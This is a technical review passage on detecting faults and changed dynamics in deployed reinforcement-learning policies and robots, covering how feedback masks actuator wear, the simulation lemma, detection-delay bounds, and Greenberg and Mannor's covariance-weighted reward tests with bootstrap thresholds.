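The method fails when a loop holds a constant target, because every window has nearly the same effort and error. The points cluster too tightly to show the slope of a line. Without a reliable line, the monitor cannot determine whether a window with more effort fits the healthy pattern. Baldo and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their simulated loop a new random target every 50 milliseconds, so it never had time to settle. A robot that walks all day at one speed would produce much less variation in effort and error.

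A steady loop can also hide a weak actuator from other monitors. Isermann distinguishes *additive* faults, such as a sensor offset, from *multiplicative* faults, which change how strongly one signal affects another. Loss of actuator effectiveness is multiplicative because it scales the command u by a factor e. When u is zero, e·u is zero whatever e is, so no data from that moment can reveal the fault. When u is constant but not zero, a weak actuator can look the same as a slightly larger load.

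One solution is to make the machine move. Isermann describes tests on the motor that drives a cabin-pressure valve in a passenger aircraft. The valve's target rose and fell slowly while the loop was running, and software estimated the motor's electrical resistance and friction from its voltage, current, speed and position. The software could distinguish ten faults. Isermann suggests adding a brief test signal during periods when the voltage stays nearly constant.

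Baldo and colleagues mention other ways of doing this, including adding a small oscillation to a suspect actuator's commands and temporarily changing the controller so that a faulty machine would become unstable. They warn that such tests are risky during normal operation. For the factory robot, a short routine of standard movements at the start of each shift would be a safer way to get varied data, and it would let engineers compare the same movements from week to week.

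The effort-error method has a second blind spot, which varying the targets does not remove. If the command is a fixed multiple of the current error, as in the worked example, effort depends only on the error. With squared error, J is always E/1.21, however weak the actuator becomes, so every window stays on the healthy line and the residual stays at zero until the machine fails. The monitor works only with a controller whose effort can change while its error stays the same.

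### Do learned policies mask faults in the same way?

Whether feedback hides a fault depends largely on what the policy can observe and remember. A policy that sees only the current state, like the controller u = −1.1x, has no record of accumulated error, so a steady load on a weak motor leaves a steady error. The reward reflects that error if it measures the right quantity. A policy with a memory of recent steps can compensate for the weak motor, but only if it learned to do so during training.

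Training a policy on damaged robots does not guarantee that it will compensate well for damage. It compensates better if it also receives information about which joint is weak. On simulated robots with worn joints, Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary policy, a policy trained on worn joints, and a policy trained on worn joints that also received estimates of each joint's health. For a four-legged robot on flat ground, the average returns were 12.4, 18.2 and 36.1, respectively. When a robot arm had to stack cubes, the success rates were 12.2%, 11.1% and 27.4%, so training on worn joints alone did not help with that task. Replacing the estimates for each joint with a single number for overall damage reduced performance to 82% of the full method's.

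Zhang and colleagues tested damage far too severe for a feedback loop to plausibly hide, including joints that had stopped responding. Their results therefore show that some policies compensate better than others, but not how long a learned policy could keep gradual wear from lowering the reward. Better compensation may well lengthen that period, in which case their health estimates would also be useful as a monitor, much like the drone's fault estimates.

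The linear controller doubles its correction when the deviation doubles, at least until the actuator saturates, so an engineer can calculate the point of instability in advance. A neural network's correction doesn't have to grow so regularly, especially in states that were rare in training. The network may compensate well for a 20% loss and badly for a 30% loss, and engineers usually have to test it to find out. The hovercraft's controller also contained a small neural network that kept adapting as it ran, so it could compensate in a way that a frozen policy can't.

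### Would a penalty for effort reveal the fault?

Designers often subtract a penalty for effort from the reward to discourage wasteful movement. When masking a fault takes extra effort, this penalty can reveal the fault if its weight is large enough. With the PI controller and the steady load of 5, a penalty of 0.1u², calculated from the average command, would rise from 2.5 per step with a healthy actuator to 3.9 at e = 0.8, which is a large change compared with a noise variance of 1. A penalty of 0.001u² would rise only from 0.025 to 0.039, and the noise would hide the change. In a separate log of u, the 25% rise in the average command is the same whatever weight the designer chose.

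For the controller u = −1.1x without a load, a penalty on effort does not change the percentage by which the fault worsens the reward. If the reward is −x² − c·u², where c is the weight on effort, it equals −(1 + 1.21c)x², so it gets worse by the same 10% at e = 0.8 for any value of c.

If the reward penalizes the force the actuator delivers instead of the force the policy commands, a fault can even look like an improvement. As the table shows, a worn actuator delivers less force even though the policy commands more. If the reward is −x² − (e·u)², its average rises from −2.23 with a healthy actuator to −1.98 at e = 0.8, and it returns to the healthy level only when the actuator has lost about half its strength. An engineer should therefore check whether an effort penalty uses commanded or measured force before relying on it to reveal wear.

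Penalising effort also changes the policy that training produces. For this system, as the weight on effort becomes very large, the best linear controller approaches u = −0.37x. Because its corrections are so gentle, losing a fifth of the actuator's strength raises the variance by about 72%, from 3.3 to 5.6, which makes the fault far easier to see than with u = −1.1x. But the loop becomes unstable at a 45% loss, compared with 82% for the stronger controller.

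## Why the reward falls late or not at all

Besides masking, several causes unrelated to feedback control can keep the reward level after a fault, even if the policy makes no correction.

### What the score misses

A reward measures only what its designer included. If the factory robot is rewarded for holding a commanded speed, a gearbox that runs hotter every week doesn't affect the reward until the heat slows the robot down. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a similar problem in software. A separate service runs the programs that a model writes, checks their answers and measures how long they take. If the service degrades but still returns verdicts, the recorded times may change while the share of correct answers looks normal, in which case a reward based on correctness alone would not reveal the problem.

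Reward gains at some steps can cancel losses at others. Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pole in Pendulum, a simulated task in which the policy has to keep a pole upright. The reward got worse at some steps, but the average over the whole signal could go up, so an alarm set for a falling average would not have sounded. When they lengthened the pole, some rewards fell but those at the steadiest steps rose slightly, so a test that gave those steps the most weight produced misleading results.

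The effects of a shift may also appear long after it happens. The robot policies that Jadhav and colleagues monitor are scored as succeeding or failing only when an episode ends, and in simulation every failed episode ran to the task's time limit. An arm that drops its object two seconds into such an episode therefore gets its bad score only when time runs out. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar delay in a language model during training, where the number of turns the model took per episode became erratic about fifteen training steps before the reward fell.

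Noise can hide a drop in reward that has already happened. When Greenberg and Mannor tripled the penalty on control in Pendulum, a test on the average reward, with its threshold set for a 5% chance of a false alarm in 30 episodes, did not detect the change. The reward at some steps of an episode has up to 100,000 times the variance of the reward at others, so the noisiest steps dominate a plain average. Tests that accounted for this detected the change every time.

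In many deployments nobody measures the reward. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an ordinary policy no longer needs rewards once it has stopped learning, and that computing them can take equipment the finished robot doesn't carry. They cite robots that learned to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids while thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers supplied the data for their rewards. A policy trained in simulation may have received rewards based on simulator variables that no real sensor measures. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who provides the rewards and then leaves, while the task stays the same. Operators can train a second model to estimate the missing reward, but its estimates can be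 wrong too.

Some agents with several goals are an exception, because they need their reward so far as an input when choosing actions. In one of Vamplew and Foale's examples, an agent receives 4 points towards one of two goals at random, then chooses which goal gets another 4. Its final score is the lower of the two totals. An agent with access to its current points scores 4 every time, while one without access has to guess and averages 2. Operators of such an agent have to keep measuring the reward, so a monitor can use those measurements too.

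### The exact effect of changed dynamics

If someone does record the reward, a short derivation gives the exact effect of a change in dynamics on the return of a frozen policy. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onwards, where each step counts γ times as much as the previous one and γ is just below 1. Let Q be the table whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability, under the old dynamics, that the policy takes the robot from state s to state s′ in one step. Let P be the same table for the new dynamics. Let r list the average reward in each state, and let V_Q and V_P list the values under the old and new dynamics.

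The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever the robot goes next:

V_Q = r + γQV_Q and V_P = r + γPV_P

Subtracting one equation from the other, and adding and subtracting γPV_Q, gives

V_P − V_Q = γP(V_P − V_Q) + γ(P − Q)V_Q

Collecting the value differences on the left and solving for them gives

V_P − V_Q = γ(I − γP)⁻¹(P − Q)V_Q

where I is the identity matrix. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes this equality under the name "simulation lemma". The derivation assumes that the shift leaves r alone. If the reward also depends on where a step ends, r changes with the dynamics, and the one-step effect has to include that change as well.

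The factor (P − Q)V_Q is the effect of a single step. It is the expected old value of the robot's next state under the new dynamics, minus the same expectation under the old dynamics. The factor (I − γP)⁻¹ equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, so it adds up the single-step effects over the states the robot goes on to visit under the new dynamics.

Consider a robot that can be cool, hot or stopped, with one step per hour. It receives a reward of 1 per hour while it runs and nothing once it has stopped for good. A hot robot stops with probability 0.1 each hour and otherwise stays hot. Under the old dynamics a cool robot stays cool, while under the new ones it becomes hot with probability 0.01 each hour. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the old value of being cool is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and the value of being hot is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9) = 9.2. One step of the new dynamics therefore lowers the expected value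 of the next state by 0.01 × (100 − 9.2) = 0.91. The robot faces this loss in every hour that it is still cool, so the total discounted loss is 0.91 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 45. The value of being cool falls from 100 to 55 at the moment the dynamics change, but every robot that is still running records a reward of exactly 1. In a large fleet, the average reward ten hours later would still be 0.97.

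The equality also shows when the return doesn't change at all. Each row of P and Q sums to 1, so the shift moves probability between next states without changing the total. If it moves probability only between states that had equal values, the expected value of the next state stays the same. Then (P − Q)V_Q is zero in every state and V_P = V_Q, however large the shift is.

For example, suppose the factory robot used to leave the loading dock by the left aisle nine times in ten. A worn motor now pulls it to one side, so it takes the right aisle nine times in ten. If the aisles are equally quick, the return doesn't change, and a monitor of the return can't detect the shift. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deliberately uses this kind of indifference to simplify planning. It argues that two models of the world are interchangeable if they lead to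 the same value calculations for the policies and value functions that matter, so a planner need not model everything correctly. Individual rewards may still change, because two states can have the same value when one gives a reward now and the other gives a larger reward later.

*MoMA* (2024) writes the value difference as an average of the single-step effects, weighted by how often the policy visits each state under the new dynamics, so gains in some states can cancel losses in others. If a shift adds 2 to the value of the next state in 30% of visits and subtracts 3 in 20% of visits, the average is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Rarely visited states also have little weight, so the return barely changes if a robot loses torque that it needs only in rare stumbles.

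### How loose the worst-case bound is

Engineers who don't know P or V_Q can turn to a worst-case bound. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the shift moves in any state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward mechanism is unchanged, the usual bound is

|V_P − V_Q| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the lowest bound that can hold for every shift of size δ:

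|V_P − V_Q| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

The table compares the two at γ = 0.99, where no value can be higher than 100.

| Probability moved (δ) | Usual bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |
| 0.8 | 7,920 | 98.8 |

The usual bound allows a loss greater than the whole value once a shift moves slightly more than 1% of the probability. Its proof adds a further share δ of misplaced probability at every step, so the total soon exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the old and new distributions of states. At least (1 − δ)ᵗ of this overlap remains after t steps, so the misplaced probability can approach 1 but never exceed it.

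Even the best possible bound is a poor predictor of the loss from a particular shift. The overheating robot has δ = 0.01 and loses 45, close to the limit of 49.7, because once hot, it soon stops earning reward permanently. The robot that changed aisles has δ = 0.8 and loses nothing. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that sharper analysis of the gap won't help much, so improvement has to come from the objective used to train the simulator.

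### How much evidence the reward can carry

Even when the average reward stays level, the data might still contain evidence of a shift that a good enough test could find. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much evidence there is. It is the average, over data from after the shift, of the logarithm of the ratio of each observation's probability after the shift to its probability before. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

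van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, set out a rule called the data-processing inequality. If the same fixed procedure processes data from two distributions, the divergence between the results is never greater than the divergence between the originals. The procedure may be a formula or may include randomness. A reward mechanism is such a procedure, since it takes a state, an action and the next state and returns a score. A log of rewards therefore can't carry more evidence of changed dynamics than a complete log of the transitions that produced them. When the robot changes aisles, each departure from the dock adds 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76 nats to the evidence in the transitions. If the two aisles pay the same rewards at the same times, the rewards contain none.

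The rule doesn't apply if the reward mechanism itself has changed, because the procedure is no longer fixed. For instance, when the service that times programs degrades, the recorded times contain evidence of the problem that isn't in the programs or their answers. The rule also doesn't apply if the transition log is incomplete. An external speed gauge can show that a robot's own speed estimate is too high, while the robot's log of its own observations may not show this. Finally, the inequality compares the best possible test of each log, so a crude summary of the transitions may well detect less than a good test of the rewards.

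### From evidence to delay

The KL divergence also determines roughly how long detection takes. Let T be the average number of steps between false alarms, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) and other works call the average run length. The best possible delay is then approximately

delay ≈ ln T / (KL divergence per step)

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula by noting that a monitor must collect ln T nats before raising an alarm to keep false alarms that rare, and that each observation after the change supplies the KL divergence on average. According to Xie and colleagues, no method can beat this delay in the limit of very rare false alarms, and CUSUM attains it. In its standard form, CUSUM adds up the logarithms of the probability ratios, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold.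 For observations that depend on earlier ones, such as transitions, it uses the probability of each observation given those before it.

In the worn-actuator example from the discussion of masking, the deviation x follows next x = p·x + w, and a 20% loss of effectiveness (e = 0.8) raises p from 0.10 to 0.32. Given the current x, the next one is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0.10x before the fault or 0.32x after it. The divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference of their means, or (0.22x)²/2. The average of x² after the fault is 1.11, so the divergence averages 0.0484 × 1.11/2 = 0.027 nats per step.

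The reward, −x², reveals only the size of x. If a monitor treats successive rewards as independent, it can detect only that the variance of x has grown by a factor of k = 1.103. The divergence is then (k − 1 − ln k)/2, or about 0.0025 nats per step.

With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, ln T is 9.2. The formula gives a delay of about 340 steps for the transitions and about 3,700 for the rewards. The advantage of the transitions is greatest while the fault is small:

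| Effectiveness (e) | Transitions (nats per step) | Rewards (nats per step) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0063 | 0.00031 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.027 | 0.0025 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 0.137 | 0.031 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.516 | 0.246 | 2 |

By the time the rewards contain nearly as much evidence as the transitions, the actuator has lost most of its strength.

These delays were calculated under assumptions that make detection easier. The best transition test uses the exact healthy dynamics and the exact fault to look for, here a sudden loss of 20%. Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh (2025), in *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels*, note that engineers usually can't run this test because they don't know either the healthy or the faulty dynamics. A monitor that has to detect many possible faults, or gradual wear, will generally take longer. The calculation also assumes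 that the monitor measures x without error.

The reward monitor loses some evidence by treating the rewards as independent. This assumption is nearly right for the healthy machine, where successive values of x² have a correlation of 0.01, but the fault raises the correlation to 0.10. A test that took the order of the rewards into account could use this increase as evidence, but the data-processing inequality would still limit its total evidence to 0.027 nats per step.

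The formula also overestimates the delays when evidence is this weak. At 0.0025 nats per step, the rewards take 400 steps to provide one nat, and 10,000 steps between false alarms is not long by comparison. A finer approximation, which treats the CUSUM total as a continuous random walk, gives delays of roughly 170 steps for the transitions and 950 for the rewards. Detection from the transitions is then between five and six times as fast as from the rewards, rather than eleven times.

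An operator might demand at most a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm, rather than allow one every 10,000 steps on average. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that the expected delay must then grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the shift, even if the detector knows both distributions. For a fault after a million healthy steps, the logarithm in that result is about 17, compared with 9.2 in the example.

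Experiments with learned policies also suggest that the reward can respond late or not at all. Hafez and colleagues disturbed 21 frozen agents in eight ways each and applied the same threshold, three standard deviations from the healthy average, to the reward and to four measures computed from transitions. The reward crossed the threshold in 44.0% of the 168 trials, with a median delay of 184 windows, or about 9,200 steps. Each transition measure crossed it in 69% to 73% of trials, with median delays of 67 to 75 windows. At least one of the four crossed it in 89.3% of trials, but four measures also have more chances than one to cross by accident. The researchers did not test for false alarms on separate undisturbed runs, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if the reward and the combined measures had the same false alarm rate.

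## Statistical tests that find a reward drop sooner

Hafez and colleagues monitored the reward by averaging it over each 300-step window, which gives every step the same weight. If some steps are much noisier than others, or if the noise at one step helps predict the noise at another, combining the same rewards differently can detect a fall sooner. Part of the delay in detecting a problem from the reward may therefore come from the test.

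### Rewards as an episodic signal

Greenberg and Mannor developed a better test for frozen policies in *Drift Detection in Episodic Data* (2020) and again in their 2021 paper. They treat the T rewards of an episode as a single random vector, X. The episodes must be independent and identically distributed, but the rewards within an episode can depend on one another in any way. The operator also needs reference episodes from when the policy worked properly.

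The reference episodes provide estimates of the mean vector μ, which lists the average reward at each step, and the T × T covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each step's reward. Each other entry is the covariance of two steps' rewards, which is positive if they tend to be high or low together. A HalfCheetah episode has 1,000 steps, so Σ would have 500,500 distinct entries to estimate. Greenberg and Mannor averaged the rewards in blocks of 25 steps, which left 40 values per episode and 820 distinct entries in Σ.

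Their *uniform degradation test* (UDT) assumes that a fault lowers the expected reward by the same amount ε at every step and leaves Σ unchanged. It raises an alarm when the weighted sum W·X is too low, where

W = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹

and 1 is a vector of ones. The weight of each step is the sum of one row of the inverse covariance matrix. For a test in the middle of an episode, the method uses the part of Σ that covers the steps so far, so the alarm need not wait for the episode to end.

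### A two-step episode by hand

Suppose an episode has two steps with independent rewards, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 100. The inverse of Σ is then a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01, so the weighted sum is X₁ + 0.01X₂.

If a fault lowers both expected rewards by 1, the plain sum X₁ + X₂ falls by 2. Its standard deviation is √101 ≈ 10.05, so it falls by only 0.20 standard deviations. The weighted sum X₁ + 0.01X₂ falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.01² × 100) ≈ 1.005, so it falls by about one standard deviation.

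Adding up K episodes multiplies these figures by √K. If the noise is normal and a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the fall must reach 1.645 standard deviations for a 50% chance of detection. The table shows how many episodes that takes.

| Weights on the two steps | Fall in standard deviations, one episode | Episodes for an even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (plain mean) | 0.20 | 68.3 |
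| 1 and 0.1 (dividing by the standard deviation) | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 1 and 0.01 (UDT) | 1.005 | 2.7 |
| 1 and 0 (first step only) | 1.00 | 2.7 |

The plain mean would work better if it excluded the second step. Greenberg and Mannor found the same effect in HalfCheetah, where rewards are noisiest late in an episode. In some scenarios, the standard tests detected a change more often from the first 100 steps than from one or even ten full episodes.

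Correlation also affects the weights. If the two rewards have a correlation of 0.5, the weights become 1.27 and −0.05. When the second reward is high by chance, the first probably is too, so subtracting a little of the second removes some of the chance variation. The fall grows to 1.10 standard deviations. But correlation alone may not help. Two steps with the same variance get equal weights however strongly they are correlated, and the UDT is then the same as a test on the mean.

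### Why these weights are the best for a uniform fall

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the most powerful test with a given false alarm probability sets a threshold on the *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of the data if the system is healthy, divided by their probability if it is faulty. For normally distributed rewards and a uniform fall of ε, twice the logarithm of this ratio is

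2ε·1ᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ) + ε²·1ᵀΣ⁻¹1

This expression depends on the data only through the weighted sum 1ᵀΣ⁻¹X, so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on that sum. The weights don't depend on ε, so the same test is optimal for small and large falls. With CUSUM, an engineer has to choose the size of the change in advance.

Real rewards are often far from normal. Greenberg and Mannor prove that the UDT is still at least as powerful as a test on the mean when each test covers many episodes, because sums over many independent episodes are approximately normal. The UDT's statistic then falls by G times as many standard deviations as the mean does, where

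G² = (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)(1ᵀΣ1)/T²

In the two-step example, G² is 1.01 × 101/4 = 25.5, so testing the mean takes 25.5 times as many episodes. But without normality, another test may be better than both.

### Faults that do not lower every reward

The UDT can fail badly if a fault is not uniform. Suppose a fault in the two-step episode with independent rewards raises the first reward by 0.1 and lowers the second by 5. The total reward falls by 4.9, but the weighted sum rises by 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so more data would make an alarm less likely. The UDT failed in this way on Pendulum with the longer pole.

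The weighted sum can also fall when the total reward rises. If the first reward falls by 1 and the second rises by 5, the total rises by 4 but the weighted sum falls by 0.95. This is how the covariance-based tests could detect the shortened pole in Pendulum. Whether such an alarm is useful depends on the operator. The policy may be earning more in total, but the change in its steadiest rewards could be an early sign of a fault that will get worse.

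The *partial degradation test* (PDT) assumes that a fault affects only a fraction p of the steps. For each step, it adds up that step's entry in Σ⁻¹(X − μ) across episodes, then sums the lowest pT of these totals. Greenberg and Mannor used p = 0.9, so the test ignored the tenth of the steps with the highest totals. This made it more robust than the UDT when they increased gravity in HalfCheetah, but it couldn't overcome the extreme differences between weights in Pendulum.

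The *mixed degradation test* (MDT) runs the PDT alongside a test on the plain mean and raises an alarm if either result is extreme enough. The paper's main text lists a third component, Hotelling's test, which looks for any change in the mean vector, but the appendix lists only the first two. The MDT was the only test that worked in every scenario, and it never did much worse than its best component.

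### Setting the threshold by simulating healthy runs

A monitor repeats its test many times, and each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. In the Pendulum experiments, the monitor ran 20 times per episode for 30 episodes and looked back over two periods each time, which makes 1,200 tests. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm would be very likely. Dividing the 5% by 1,200 would keep false alarms rare, but it would be stricter than necessary because the tests share much of their data.

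Greenberg and Mannor's solution is BFAR, short for *bootstrap for false alarm rate control*. A bootstrap creates artificial data by drawing repeatedly from real data. Many bootstraps draw individual samples, which would destroy the correlations between the rewards in an episode, so BFAR draws whole episodes:

1. Draw episodes at random from the reference set, with repeats allowed, and join them into an artificial healthy run. For Pendulum this takes 60 episodes, 30 to fill the longer lookback period and 30 to monitor.
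2. Run every test at every point where the real monitor would run it. Convert each result into a p-value, which is roughly the share of healthy samples of the same length that score at least as low.
3. Record the smallest p-value in the run.
4. Repeat this many times, and set the alarm threshold at the 5% quantile of the smallest p-values.

With 1,000 artificial runs, the threshold is close to the 50th lowest of the recorded values, so about 50 of the healthy runs would have contained a false alarm. The method can handle several tests and lookback periods at once because it takes the smallest p-value across all of them. Adding another test usually makes the threshold stricter for the others.

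The p-values come from a separate bootstrap, and with B samples they can't be lower than 1/(B + 1). If more than 5% of the healthy runs reach this minimum, the threshold equals it, and the monitor can never raise an alarm. Increasing B or accepting more false alarms fixes this.

BFAR needs to run only once, before deployment. It took about 30 minutes per environment and test on one processor core.

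### Results in three simulated environments

Greenberg and Mannor trained agents with A2C on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated person who has to walk without falling. They froze each agent, recorded reference episodes and then changed the environment. They aimed for a 5% chance of a false alarm over a whole monitored run.

| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
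| Reference episodes | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Episodes in a monitored run | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Lookback periods (episodes) | 3 and 30 | 5 and 50 | 3 and 30 |
| Test points per episode | 20 | 40 | 10 |

They raised the cost of control in all three environments. In Pendulum, they also changed the pole's length and mass and added noise to the actions. In HalfCheetah, they changed mass and gravity, and in Humanoid, they changed leg size. They ran each scenario 100 times, with healthy episodes before the change in every run.

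All the tests raised false alarms in close to 5% of runs on unchanged environments. With a hundred runs, this estimate is rough, because a true rate of 5% would usually produce between one and nine false alarms.

The covariance-based tests detected the higher control costs in all three environments, and the noisy actions in Pendulum, in every run, usually within a few episodes. The plain mean test, CUSUM and Hotelling's test had very poor detection rates in these scenarios. The mean test missed the tripled control cost in Pendulum because the noisiest rewards come early in an episode and hide the extra cost. The reward is much steadier later in the episode, so the same extra cost is easier to detect there.

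Smaller changes took longer to detect. In HalfCheetah, the five-episode lookback quickly detected a 30% rise in control cost, but a 10% rise required the 50-episode lookback. The conference slides *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic RL* (2021) give an example where the MDT has a 40% chance of detecting the degradation after 10,000 steps. Only the HalfCheetah runs were that long, so the 10,000 steps correspond to ten HalfCheetah episodes.

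The most striking results come from changes that suit the method. A higher control cost lowers the reward at every step where the frozen policy uses force, which is close to the uniform fall that the UDT assumes. Changes to the machine, such as a longer pole, gave less consistent results. The experiments used sudden changes, so they don't show how soon the tests would detect wear that builds up over months.

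### What the tests need from the operator

These tests assume a fixed policy. If the policy keeps learning, μ and Σ change even in a healthy system, and the old reference episodes no longer apply. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that deployed agents should never stop learning, because their environments keep changing. An operator who follows that advice would have to record new reference episodes after every significant update or do without these tests.

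These tests need enough clean reference data. Greenberg suggests using recordings from the test period before a product goes on sale. In HalfCheetah, 300 reference episodes were enough to set the false alarm rate reliably, and even 100 gave similar detection rates in the two scenarios tested. If the factory robot's episodes last ten minutes, 300 of them take 50 hours. However, this check used single tests. A threshold for hundreds of repeated tests depends on rarer events, so setting it may take more data. Simpler monitors can work with less. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes one that uses 20 reference episodes to record the normal ranges of many statistics from a game's objects. Using fewer episodes mainly increased its false alarms.

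*Independent episodes.* BFAR shuffles the reference episodes, which removes any correlation between neighbouring ones. Suppose the factory floor is more slippery on humid days, so that returns from successive episodes have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further episode. The average return over 30 episodes then has 2.9 times the variance that shuffled episodes would suggest. A single test on that average, designed for a 5% false alarm rate, would have a rate of about 17%. A sensible check is to run the finished monitor on healthy episodes in their original order and count the alarms. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) recommends a similar check after testing e-detectors, which accumulate evidence of a change and come with a mathematical limit on false alarms. On real streams of forecasts, the e-detectors raised an alarm in 135 of 135 runs at every threshold tested.

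The method requires someone to keep measuring the reward after deployment, which many operators don't do. It also requires rewards that are informative throughout the episode. If each episode produces only one score at the end, the method has no covariance within the episode to use and works much like an ordinary test on independent samples.

Comparing policies by pass-or-fail scores can require a lot of data. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulated two sequential tests that decide whether a new robot policy succeeds more often than the old one. When the true difference was eight percentage points, one test took 700 episodes on average and detected the improvement in 86% of simulations; the other took 920 and detected it in 61%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops a sequential comparison that can use finer scores than pass or fail.

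### Newer tests and missing comparisons

Recent theory has reduced how much an engineer must know in advance. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) develops a detector that, unlike CUSUM, doesn't require the exact healthy and faulty distributions. It works for data that stay within fixed limits, but it assumes independence. An operator could apply it to each episode's total reward, but would lose the evidence inside the episode. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* allows some dependence and proves a limit on the detection delay for a two-state sequence in which each value depends on the one before. Rewards that stay correlated for hundreds of steps are much more complicated than that sequence.

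*DARLING* (2026) deals with dependence by keeping a separate record of rewards for each combination of state, action and step in the episode, and testing each record for a change. This suits environments with few states, but a walking robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. The method is also designed for agents that are still learning, and it makes them try particular actions at intervals to collect the data it needs.

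*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses recorded data to test whether the *optimal* policy has changed, and finds the most recent stretch of data without a change. This helps an engineer choose data for retraining. The test doesn't directly show whether the current policy is doing worse, since a heavier load could lower every policy's reward without changing which policy is best.

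Smoothing the returns before testing them can make a detector look faster than it is. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two cooperating agents for 40,000 episodes and changed the task halfway through. They compared three detectors, running each one three times for each type of change. All three used the same test, which raises an alarm when recent values barely overlap with slightly older ones. The table shows the results when the reward formula changed.

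| Input to the test | Average delay (episodes) | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Raw returns | 18,424 (detected in one run of three) | 0 |
| Average of the last eight returns | 104 | 298 |
| Variability of that average (the researchers' method) | 251 | 11 |

The fastest apparent detection, from the smoothed returns, may have been a false alarm. With 298 alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67, an alarm would probably have occurred within about 100 episodes even if nothing had changed, and alarms were no more frequent after the change than before it. Neighbouring averages share seven of their eight returns, so they drift together, and two short stretches can easily differ by chance. The researchers' own method raised an alarm only about once every 1,900 episodes before the change, which makes its delay of 251 episodes more convincing. Setting each detector to the same false alarm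 rate, as BFAR does, would allow a fairer comparison, but BFAR isn't suitable while the agents are still learning.

Newer comparisons of monitors for frozen policies leave out the covariance-weighted tests. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors, and the one most like those tests is a CUSUM that can take the reward as its input. Hafez and colleagues compared their measures only with the windowed mean in HalfCheetah, where Greenberg and Mannor had found the mean to be a weak test. The 44.0% detection rate for the reward therefore comes from one simple test, and a better one might have detected more of the disturbances.

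Their experiment produced too little data for the weighted test in the form that Greenberg and Mannor used for HalfCheetah. Each agent had 14 healthy episodes before the disturbance. A covariance matrix for 40 values per episode estimated from 14 episodes has no inverse, so the weights 1ᵀΣ⁻¹ can't be computed. The researchers would have had to record more healthy episodes, divide each episode into fewer blocks or simplify the matrix, for example by ignoring correlations between distant steps.

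## Detecting unfamiliar observations and changed dynamics

An operator can monitor logged transitions even if nobody measures the reward. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) detectors flag data that are unlike the data from training or from a healthy reference period. Each detector checks either whether an observation is unusual or whether the next observation is unusual given the current observation and action.

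Observations can become unfamiliar without any change in the dynamics, and the reverse can also happen. Under new lighting, the factory robot's camera images are unusual, but its legs respond to commands as they always did. With a weak motor, the robot may stay in familiar postures while moving less than its commands call for. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between a policy that reaches states it rarely met in training and a policy whose environment now follows different transition probabilities.

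### Why late readings look normal

Suppose a slow data link delivers every sensor reading one step late. Each reading is genuine, so the readings' averages, ranges and correlations with one another stay the same. A detector that examines readings one at a time will miss the delay.

The machine from the discussion of masking shows what a detector gains by including the action. Its deviation x follows next x = 1.2x + u + w, where the command u is −1.1x and the noise w has variance 1. Suppose the readings of x in a healthy log are delayed by one step while the commands stay in place. The variance of the readings stays at 1.01. A detector that includes the action predicts each reading as 1.2 times the previous reading plus the command. In the healthy log, the average squared error of this prediction is 1, the variance of the noise. In the altered log, it rises to 5.4 because each command is paired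 with a reading that did not cause it.

### How detectors score a step

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an observation x lies from the healthy average μ, taking into account how the sensors usually vary together:

z = (x − μ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(x − μ)

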